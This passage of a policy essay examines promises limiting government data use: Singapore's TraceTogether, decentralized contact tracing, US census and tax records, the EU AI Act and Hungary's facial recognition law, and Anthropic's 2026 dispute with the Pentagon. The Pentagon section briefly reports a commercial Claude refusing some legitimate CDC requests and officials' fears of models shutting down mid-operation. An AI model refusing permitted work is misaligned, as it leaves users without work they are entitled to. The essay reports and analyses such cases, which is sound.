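Gerald Giam, an opposition member, argued against the exceptions in January, saying that fewer people would take part if they suspected any use other than contact tracing, and that Australia had ruled out criminal investigations for its own app, according to BloombergQuint's *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving Murder*. Tan replied that every country is different. Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, blamed the "blanket assurances" that several ministers had given since mid-2020.

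The narrower promise seems to have held. In April 2022 the home affairs minister told Parliament that the May 2020 murder was still the only case in which the police had requested the data (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, 2022). By 1 February 2024 the government had dismantled the system and deleted all the data except what the police held from the murder case (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024). The police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction, even though it was no use to them.

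That is a better record than the first promise, but the limits were only mildly tested. The data lasted only 25 days, and the police could still order phone and bank records under section 20, so they had little need for contact-tracing data. The public also has only the government's word for this record, because a member of Parliament's proposal for an independent channel to investigate misuse led only to an investigator inside the government's own data office. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, and the Parliament that wrote the limits in two days could have removed them as quickly.

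### Matching on the phone

On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google announced a system that needed no such promise. Their *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains that each phone broadcasts random identifiers, which change every 10 to 20 minutes, and stores the ones it hears. A user who tests positive can agree to publish the keys to the identifiers their phone has sent. Every phone downloads the published list at least once a day, compares it with its own records and warns its owner if it finds a match. The health authority sees the published keys. When someone gets a warning, the authority also learns the day and length of the contact and the signal strength, but no names.

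Engineers call TraceTogether centralized because a government server issues the codes and works out who met whom, whereas in a decentralized system the phones do both. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a system at about the same time, and argued that its server could not be "coerced or subpoenaed" into handing over contacts because it never had them.

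If Singapore had used such a system in May 2020 and the police had served a section 20 order, the ministry could have produced only a list of random numbers from people who had tested positive, which every phone already downloaded. The murdered man's phone would have held more random numbers, with no database to link them to names. If the police had also seized and unlocked a suspect's phone, they could in principle have checked whether either phone had recorded the other's numbers. That might have confirmed a suspicion about someone they had already found, but it could not have identified everyone who had been near the victim.

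TraceTogether's promise failed because the ministry could read the codes. The minister's statement did not change the law, so the general power to demand data under section 20 applied to the ministry's records as it did to a bank's. Using the same power on the decentralized system would have yielded almost nothing. The decentralized design is a foreclosure guarantee, and it would have worked even if no one in the government had read section 20.

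The guarantee depends on who controls the software. In June 2020, an update to TraceTogether began collecting users' national identity numbers. Apple and Google limited such changes by giving only public health authorities access to their contact-tracing system, barring the apps from asking for location, and keeping the ability to switch the system off region by region. Users therefore relied less on a minister and more on two American companies, which could change the system with their own updates. But a hostile update would have exposed mainly future meetings, because phones and servers in the design of Troncoso and colleagues delete their data after 14 days.

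### What the decentralized design gave up

Singapore considered the Apple and Google system but decided against it. In an interview with CNN on 16 June 2020, published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Balakrishnan said that tracers needed to know when, where and from whom people had caught the virus. Many carriers had no symptoms, and he thought that only following the chains of transmission would find them. He also wanted a person to break the news to those at risk. Troncoso and colleagues deny that such apps can show who infected whom, because they record only that two phones were close. They are right about the data, but a list of names still gives human tracers somewhere to start. Singapore's government said that its digital tools cut the average tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half, though it did not say how much of the reduction came from TraceTogether.

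A decentralized app also tells its users very little. *Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* points out that people who get a warning do not learn where the contact happened, so they cannot judge details such as whether they were wearing a mask. *Privacy versus Public Health?* attributes the disappointing results of many apps partly to their decentralized design. It argues that a central server holding pseudonyms would let people report symptoms before a test confirmed the infection, and that the health benefits a country forgoes are an ethical loss too.

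It is hard to establish how much less effective decentralized apps are at tracing, partly because they hide the data researchers would need to measure it. Malekinejad, Mendez-Lizarraga and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming a Pandemic Tool Into a Public Health Asset*, cite modelling studies which suggest that these apps prevented many infections where enough people used them. They also surveyed 22 experts, mostly people who had helped run such apps. Of the 20 who answered the question about barriers, 15 named mistrust of government as a major one. A centralized app may trace better per user but still do less good if people refuse to install it, unless the government can require them to, as Singapore's could.

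The same experts wanted future systems to feed into disease surveillance and to cover other airborne diseases. This is a sensible wish for epidemiologists, but it also suggests that a system built to hold little information will face pressure to hold more once the argument over its launch has died down.

### Census secrecy in wartime

Americans answered the 1940 census under a law that made individual answers confidential. The researchers Anderson and Seltzer have documented how section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act set that secrecy aside in March 1942, three months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The section allowed the commerce secretary to give other agencies individual records for use in the war. The Census Bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

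The Census Bureau's block-by-block figures alerted officials to neighbourhoods in seven states where Japanese Americans lived, while the government was forcing them from the West Coast into camps. In August 1943 the Secret Service, investigating reported threats against the president, also asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, and the bureau supplied names. Scientific American's *Confirmed* describes how Anderson and Seltzer found the evidence decades later. The bureau had no record of the request, but the Commerce Department's chief clerk had kept copies of the correspondence. Fordham University reports that the two researchers concluded the bureau had broken no law, because the 1942 act permitted what it did.

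The wartime provision expired in 1947. According to the notes to the statute published by OpenJurist, Congress wrote the census law, including its secrecy rule, into the U.S. Code as Title 13 in 1954 and strengthened it in 1962. The 1962 amendment barred other agencies from demanding the copies of census forms that people and businesses keep, and made those copies immune from legal process. In 2020, Singapore's government left out this kind of protection, which a general power like section 20 cannot get around.

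Even so, the bureau still holds the names, and Congress could suspend their secrecy again with another act. The 1942 act applied to answers people had already given, so they could no longer refuse. Someone deciding whether to answer a census today has to trust every Congress that will sit while the records exist.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

U.S. tax returns are the clearest current example. Federal law keeps them confidential, with exceptions, one of which lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) help agencies investigating crimes unrelated to tax. Many immigrants without legal status file returns, and for years the IRS encouraged them to do so. In 2025 it agreed to give immigration enforcement the addresses of people the government wanted to deport.

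The government argued that the exception covered these requests because staying in the country after a final deportation order can be a crime. Its opponents replied that Congress had meant the exception for investigations of particular suspects, and that the immigration authorities were using it to locate a very large number of people at once. Federal judges reached different conclusions in 2025 and 2026.

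As in Singapore, the statute already contained the power that threatened the promise, and people had relied on the government's usual behavior. Unlike the Japanese Americans of 1942, immigrants can respond by not filing tax returns next year, which would cost the Treasury money. That gives the government some reason for restraint, but it doesn't protect people whose addresses the IRS already has.

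### Facts that nobody collected

These protections all apply to data that somebody gathers. A government promises either not to collect a fact or, under purpose limitation, not to put it to a new use. AI weakens both protections because a model can infer a fact that nobody recorded from other facts that look harmless.

Suppose that 1 per cent of adults belong to a dissident group and the government has no list of members. It does hold three ordinary facts about everyone, such as a regular bus journey on Tuesday evenings, and each is ten times as common among members as among other people. The odds that a given person is a member start at 1 to 99. Each fact that fits multiplies them by ten, so after all three they are

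10 × 10 × 10 × 1/99 ≈ 10.1,

or a probability of about 91 per cent. One fact alone would have given 9 per cent. Real clues overlap, so each would add less than this, but a model can combine hundreds of them for every resident.

Records of who met whom are especially revealing. Troncoso and colleagues warn that a server can join different patients' contact lists into a map of people's relationships, then identify the people in it by comparing it with other partial maps. A pattern of meetings could point to a love affair, a congregation or a journalist's source. Staying out of the system may also reveal something, because once four in five residents carry a tracing device, a model can examine the minority who don't more closely.

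Singapore's 2021 law shows a limit of the older kind of rule. It covered data that identifies an individual and left agencies free to use anonymous or aggregated data for research and for checking on businesses. That was reasonable for epidemiology, but the block figures of 1942 also named nobody and still helped officials find people. News reports in 2004 revealed that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by ZIP code. A model that can put names back on anonymous records makes such an exemption much wider than its drafters intended.

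One remedy is to treat inferring a fact about someone as collecting it. An agency barred from asking about people's religion would also be barred from having a model estimate it, and data exempt from police demands would stay exempt after a model had turned it into a score. Agencies might break this rule by accident or on purpose, since a score labelled "priority" can depend on religion without mentioning it. Outside testers could check for this by running the system on volunteers whose religion they know and comparing scores across religious groups. They would need access to the system, and the law would need a limit on how much the scores may differ, since some legitimate scores will also vary between groups.

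Another option is to extend the decentralized approach, so that a model runs on the citizen's own phone and sends the government only the answer it needs. A benefits office could learn that someone qualifies for a payment without receiving the bank statements that prove it. This protects the statements only if no one else will give them to the government. In the spring of 2020, Israel allowed its government to track the mobile phones of people with suspected infections, and Taiwan tracked the phones of people in quarantine. A state with such records, or one that buys location data from brokers, could estimate who had met whom even if every resident used the Apple and Google system.

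## The European ban on live facial recognition and Hungary's test of it

The European Union has put some limits on government AI into a law that none of its 27 member countries can repeal alone, whereas Singapore could have repealed its limits on contact-tracing data by itself. Six weeks after the first of the EU limits took effect, Hungary's parliament gave the police the power to use facial recognition to identify people at banned marches.

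### What Article 5 forbids

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its Article 5 bans certain uses of AI. It bans social scoring, in which an authority rates people over time on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion to what they did. A city that refused a child a nursery place because the parents had quarrelled with neighbours would be breaking this rule. Article 5 also bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously distort someone's decision and cause significant harm, or probably will. A ministry whose chatbot quietly favoured a pension reform might well fall outside this ban, because the shifts in opinion that persuasion experiments measure are hard to describe as significant harm to anyone in particular.

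The police may use live facial recognition in public places only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. They may look for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or try to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life. They may also look for someone suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

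Even then, the country must already have a law allowing such searches, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete what they collected. They must also report each use to the regulators. People at a banned march in Hungary risked a fine, and the organisers up to a year in prison, so neither offence came near the four-year threshold.

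The bans applied from 2 February 2025, but the penalties only from 2 August. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether regulators may fine its public authorities, so a police force that breaks the ban may pay nothing.

In 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add to the AI Act a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. They did not change the rules on live facial recognition, but they agreed to postpone the act's requirements for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Those requirements include the main limits on using facial recognition on recorded images.

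### Live or afterwards

The act defines "real-time" identification as capturing a face, comparing it and identifying the person without significant delay. Short delays still count as real-time, so that the police can't get round the ban by waiting a few minutes. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place where the face was captured.

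Hungarian police send pictures to a state forensic institute, which compares them with photographs from identity documents. The government could therefore argue that it identifies people afterwards, which Article 5 doesn't ban. Critics say the institute could return a name while the march is still going on, and Biometric Update, a trade news site, describes the 2025 law as permitting live use. The law set no minimum delay, so both views can be right. A fine that arrives by post three weeks after a march is hard to call real-time identification, but it may frighten people as much as live identification would.

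The postponed high-risk rules would have closed much of this gap. They forbid the police to run untargeted searches of recorded footage or searches with no link to a criminal offence, and they require approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours. An older EU directive on police data, which already applied in 2025, allows the police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. Using it to fine peaceful marchers probably wasn't, so Hungary's plan looks unlawful even if Article 5 did not cover it.

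### Why leaving a union costs more than repealing a law

A national parliament that bans live facial recognition can lift the ban a year later by a simple majority. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act can change only if the Commission proposes an amendment, the European Parliament passes it, and at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, agree. Hungary has about 2 per cent of that population, so it cannot change the article alone.

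The Court of Justice of the EU can also rule against a member state, and that state's government does not appoint most of the judges. If the state ignores the ruling, the court can fine it. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier judgment on asylum. When Hungary refused, the Commission deducted the money from its EU payments. This is a considerable improvement on the Hong Kong agreement, which named no court.

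A government can still leave the EU, but it would lose its subsidies and its access to the single market. An outside court has much less power over a state that would lose little by leaving. In 2019 Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, apparently after using facial recognition to find him. The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe rather than the EU, ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights. By then Russia was no longer a member of the Council, and the judgment was unlikely to change what its police did.

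The EU can also put pressure on a member state by withholding funds. It withheld more than €35 billion from Hungary under Viktor Orbán, its prime minister from 2010, over corruption, the rule of law and other concerns, according to the Washington Blade, an American LGBTQ newspaper.

All of these penalties arrive late. Suppose that breaking a rule will cost a government F, that the chance of its being punished is s, and that the punishment takes n years. If d is again the weight the ruler places on next year compared with this one, the threat is worth

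s · dⁿ · F

to him today. Hungary passed its law against showing homosexuality to minors in 2021, the Commission sued in 2022, and the court ruled in April 2026, nearly five years after the law. With F at 100, certain punishment and a five-year wait, the threat is worth 59 to a patient ruler with d at 0.9. To one with d at 0.5 it is worth about 3. A prime minister with an election due next spring is likely to be closer to the second.

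### The law of March 2025

ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026) records that early in 2025 the organisers of Budapest Pride, the annual LGBTQ march, heard that they "should not bother preparing" it. On 18 March parliament passed Act III of 2025 in a single day. It added section 13/A to the law on assemblies, banning gatherings that showed content the 2021 law kept from minors. Participants faced fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500, and bne IntelliNews reports that they could not do community service instead.

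The same act widened the police's use of facial recognition, which had been limited to petty offences that carried a possible jail term. According to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, they could now use it for every petty offence, including jaywalking. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, called this a disproportionate restriction because the law took no account of how serious the offence was. In April parliament also amended the constitution so that children's rights to moral, physical and spiritual development took precedence over every other right, including the right to assemble, except the right to life, as NHPR's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to ban LGBTQ+ public events* (2025) explains.

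This left little room for a legal challenge within Hungary. The country's supreme court upheld the police bans that year, so anyone seeking a remedy had to turn to the European Commission or the EU's Court of Justice.

In April, rights groups and European legislators called on the EU to act, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ+ surveillance, PM linked to digital ID*. The Commission said it was examining the law. In late May, twenty member states urged the Commission to use the means at its disposal. Three days before the march, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen publicly asked Hungary to let it go ahead, but the Commission had not opened a case against the new law by then.

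The Commission had some reason for caution, because losing a weak case would have encouraged other governments. But the march was only 102 days after the vote. The court can order a state to suspend a law while a case is pending, sometimes within weeks, but the Commission could have asked for this only if it had started a case. By the time it could see how Hungary used the power, the march would be over and fear would already have kept some people away.

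### Budapest, 28 June 2025

The police banned the march, but the mayor, Gergely Karácsony, held it as a city event. The Washington Blade puts the crowd at more than 100,000. Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, estimates a quarter of a million, and the organisers claimed 350,000 to 400,000. Even the lowest of these figures is far higher than the attendance at earlier Prides. The police did not intervene, and the following month they said they would not pursue the participants.

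A big crowd protected its members partly because the police could not have dealt with everyone. If the police could process 5,000 fines of €500, each marcher in a crowd of 10,000 would have a 50 per cent chance of a fine and an expected loss of €250. In a crowd of 250,000, the chance would be 2 per cent and the expected loss €10. The larger the crowd people expected, the safer it was to join, much as in Leipzig. Automation would remove this protection, because if software matched every face and sent out every letter, each marcher would expect to lose the full €500 whatever the size of the crowd. The government would still have had to collect money from 250,000 angry voters less than a year before an election, which may have worried it more than processing the fines.

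The organisers had less protection than the marchers. Police also banned the October march in Pécs, a city in the south. Prosecutors charged Mayor Karácsony in January 2026 and Géza Buzás-Hábel, a teacher who organised the Pécs march, in February, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). A government that cannot punish a crowd can still punish its few organisers, and it can identify them without facial recognition.

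### After the election

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a landslide, ending Orbán's sixteen years in power. A little over a week later, on 21 April, the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 restrictions broke EU law. Human Rights Watch reported that prosecutors, citing this judgment, had dropped both cases by early June.

The police accepted the 2026 Budapest Pride without objection, although the ban was still in force. They could have explained that the EU judgment had emptied section 13/A of its content, but they did not. *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026) reports that this led Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, to suspect that the police had banned the march in 2025 because the prime minister wanted it banned and allowed it in 2026 because the government had changed. If so, a future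 government could ban it again under the same section.

On 13 October 2026 parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the ban on "portrayal" and "promotion" from the 2021 law. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reports that the new text protects minors from content that could seriously impair their development. But Federalna's *Mađarski parlament usvojio izmjene zakona o zaštiti djece* (2026) reports Human Rights Watch's warning that the restrictions used to ban Pride remained. Section 13/A relied on the deleted wording, so it may now forbid little, but parliament has not repealed it.

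The power to run facial recognition for any petty offence also seems to have survived. Six civil society groups had asked parliament in June to restore the old limits and then consult the public on which offences justify the technology, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). The petty-offence power threatens more people than any other part of the 2025 law because it applies to a farmers' blockade or a strike picket as readily as to Pride. It also gets less attention than the rest, and a newly elected government has little reason to give up a tool its police already have. Magyar's party has the two-thirds majority it needs to reverse both the act and the constitutional amendment.

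### The regulation, the crowd or the ballot

The AI Act probably did the least. In June 2025 its bans applied but its penalties did not, the Commission had not opened a case, and the Hungarian government could argue that Article 5 did not cover recorded images. Many marchers came to defy a government that had threatened them, and may have expected to be identified, so their presence isn't evidence that they trusted the act.

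The crowd did more, because it made the fines politically and practically hard to impose. But it took an election to get the law repealed and stop the charges against the organisers.

EU law then mattered a good deal, because the judgment gave prosecutors a respectable reason to drop the cases. The new government also had a financial reason to hurry, since Magyar had promised during the campaign to get Hungary's frozen EU funds released quickly. The EU's Council, where the member governments sit, ended its funding procedure against Hungary on the day of the October vote, and Robson reports that the EU agreed to release €4.2 billion. Orbán's party, Fidesz, accused the government of giving in to EU pressure, and although Fidesz is hostile to the government, the timing supports its account.

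Yet Orbán had faced the loss of far larger sums for years and kept the law in place. The money seems to have influenced him less than it influenced the opposition and perhaps voters, who could weigh what his policies were costing them. An outside enforcer of this kind helps those who want to restore a promise, so it could have done much less if the government had used surveillance to win the election.

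### The exemption for national security

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence service could therefore scan a crowd's faces live without breaking Article 5.

The case for the exemption starts with the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Governments would not have accepted a law that let a regulator in another country inspect how they track spies, and without the exemption there might have been no Article 5. An intelligence service that follows a foreign agent through a railway station also can't publish which cameras it uses. Other laws still apply to the service, including the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it orders telecom companies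 to hand over data.

But the government that wants to use the system is usually the first to decide whether the purpose is national security. Hungary has already interpreted that term broadly. In 2021 journalists revealed that Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone, had been used against Hungarian reporters, including Szabolcs Panyi. The next year the country's data protection authority found that the state's use of Pegasus had been lawful on national security grounds. By April 2026 Panyi was under investigation, and Human Rights Watch was asking the new government to drop the case.

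The word "exclusively" is meant to keep the exemption narrow. If an intelligence service identifies marchers and passes their names to the police for fines, the system has served law enforcement, so the act should apply. But someone would have to discover where the names came from, and the police file can attribute them to an anonymous tip. The exemption leaves the ban intact for a city police force that wants cameras on every corner, which is a real gain. But the ban is very weak against the agencies with the most data and secrecy, which a frightened government would turn to.

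A narrower exemption would let a judge with security clearance decide whether a use qualifies, and would exclude gatherings whose organisers had notified the police. Spies do attend demonstrations, but an agency can follow a particular suspect without identifying everyone else there.

### Who could play this part for Washington or Beijing?

No court has the authority over the United States or China that the Court of Justice has over Hungary. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but does not let individuals complain to the committee that monitors it, whose views are not binding anyway. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. Both countries can veto action by the UN Security Council. The United States also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024, but that agreement creates no court and exempts national security. Publicity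 is another possible sanction. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) lowers a country's score if its government uses unacceptable kinds of AI, but a lower score does a large country almost no harm.

The EU has come closest to being an outside enforcer for the United States. In 2015 and again in 2020, its Court of Justice struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to America, because American intelligence agencies could read the data with too few limits. The rulings threatened a lot of American business that the government wanted to protect, so in 2022 President Biden ordered new limits on surveillance and created a review court for complaints from people in approved countries. Americans cannot use that court, because the Europeans bargained for their own citizens. A later president can also withdraw the order.

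Europe has less of this kind of leverage over China. In 2025 the Irish data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly for failing to protect European users' data from access by staff in China. The fine penalized a company and did not affect what Chinese police may do with the facial data of people in Shanghai.

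## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: a supplier that says no

Companies that sell AI to a government can also try to limit how the government uses it by putting conditions in the contract. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In response, the Department banned Claude from its supply chain, and by September it had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

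### From the contract to the ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms already forbade the two uses, and the Pentagon had not recorded this as a security risk.

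That autumn the Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree, and said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk if Amodei refused. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government force companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

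Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. The recommendation for the designation rested on a memo in which an under secretary, Emil Michael, called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

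Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued an injunction suspending Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and one of the two designations. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during an active conflict. On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on nearly all its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one.

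Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth's two designations rest on differently worded laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Lin read this as a law against covert attacks, and held that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

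The evidence also went against the government. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the Department has installed it, the model does not change on its own, and the Department tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers later dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin also found that officials had skipped required steps. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's boycott.

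Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the section to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the majority observed that the Department could not keep using old models indefinitely. It accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but held that they made no difference under the section.

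Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean deliberate, deceptive subversion because the statute lists it with words such as "sabotage". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports her conclusion, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations under Section 4713. Both readings of the statutes can be right, since the same conduct can fall outside a narrow definition and inside a broad one. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252.

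The courts did disagree about why the Department acted. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which supports her conclusion. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Department excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term. Lin's explanation fits the boycott much better, because a department that merely wanted another supplier had no reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll. But the boycott was not before the D.C. Circuit, which had to explain only why the Department kept Claude out of its own supply chain. The refused term is a plausible reason for that.

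### Who should decide

The government's main argument is about democracy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that it may become part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. People who like Anthropic's limits might also object if a supplier refused to help defend an ally because its owner had investments on the other side.

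The government also worries about limits that nobody discovers until the software fails. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them for permission for any exception. An officer under attack has little time to wait for a company's answer. Michael also objected when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, which media reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the incident gave officials some reason to wonder what the company would do next time. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting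 of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations.

Anthropic agrees that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It objects to autonomous weapons because it thinks AI is not yet reliable enough, given what a mistake could do. On surveillance, Amodei told the Department that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency can lawfully buy location records without a warrant, even when AI lets it follow nearly everyone in them. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would therefore not rule out mass surveillance.

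Anthropic's supporters in court included civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many objected mainly to how the government had treated the company, which is a separate question from who should set the limits.

The government is right that elected officials should set these limits, though, as Anthropic correctly says, they have not yet done so for surveillance by AI. This does not justify the punishment, because the Department could have ended the contract and bought from another company, as Lin noted, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

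### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, the term Anthropic had refused, but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people.

But the wording OpenAI first published relied heavily on existing rules. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Department policy required human control, and a secretary of war can rewrite that policy. After much criticism, OpenAI and the Department added a commitment in early March that nobody would intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. They also agreed that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use it without a change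 to the contract.

OpenAI's staff argued that critics were paying too much attention to the contract's wording. Katrina Mulligan, who ran its national security partnerships, said that how a company deploys its model matters more. OpenAI would provide its models only through the cloud, so the Department could not install them in a drone. OpenAI would also run its own safety filters and keep engineers with security clearances involved. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

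Anthropic asked for a stronger written promise than OpenAI's, but it had almost no way to enforce one because it couldn't see what the Department typed into Claude. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. OpenAI could detect and stop some misuse if its filters work as the company described.

Filters have their own limits on a classified network. An analyst might ask a model to find which of 5,000 phones were at two addresses on the same evening. The request looks the same whether the addresses belong to a terrorist cell or a trade union. OpenAI's engineers might learn more by talking to the analysts, but secrecy law would stop them from telling the public. They could complain to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, whose members cannot reveal classified abuses either. If OpenAI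 ended the contract in protest, the public would learn that it had ended but perhaps not why.

The September ruling could weaken OpenAI's approach further. A filter that blocks a request denies a function much more directly than a contract clause does, so the majority's reading of Section 4713 might well cover filters too. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. A supplier that discovered abuse and wanted to tighten its filters might therefore first have to ask the department responsible for the abuse.

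### What a supplier can withhold

A supplier is a veto player only if the government can't get the same thing elsewhere. Suppose that n companies sell AI good enough for the job, and that each would refuse to help with mass surveillance with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is

rⁿ.

If r, each company's chance of refusing, is 80 per cent, the chance that all five companies refuse is about 33 per cent. If fear of punishment lowers r to 50 per cent, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. These figures are rough because they assume that each company decides independently, when in fact companies watch one another. A refusal may encourage others, and the support Anthropic received from employees of its rivals suggests that some of them wanted their companies to follow. But the other companies also see the punishment, which may deter them.

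The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the risks of dealing with it. Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and contractors. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, similarly warns that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

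Lin's rulings removed the harshest part of the penalty, the ban on dealing with other government agencies and with defence contractors outside their military work. If the rulings survive on appeal, a company that refuses will risk losing the Department's business and receiving a damaging label, but it probably won't risk losing most of its other customers. That would make it much easier for companies to refuse. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the D.C. Circuit had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

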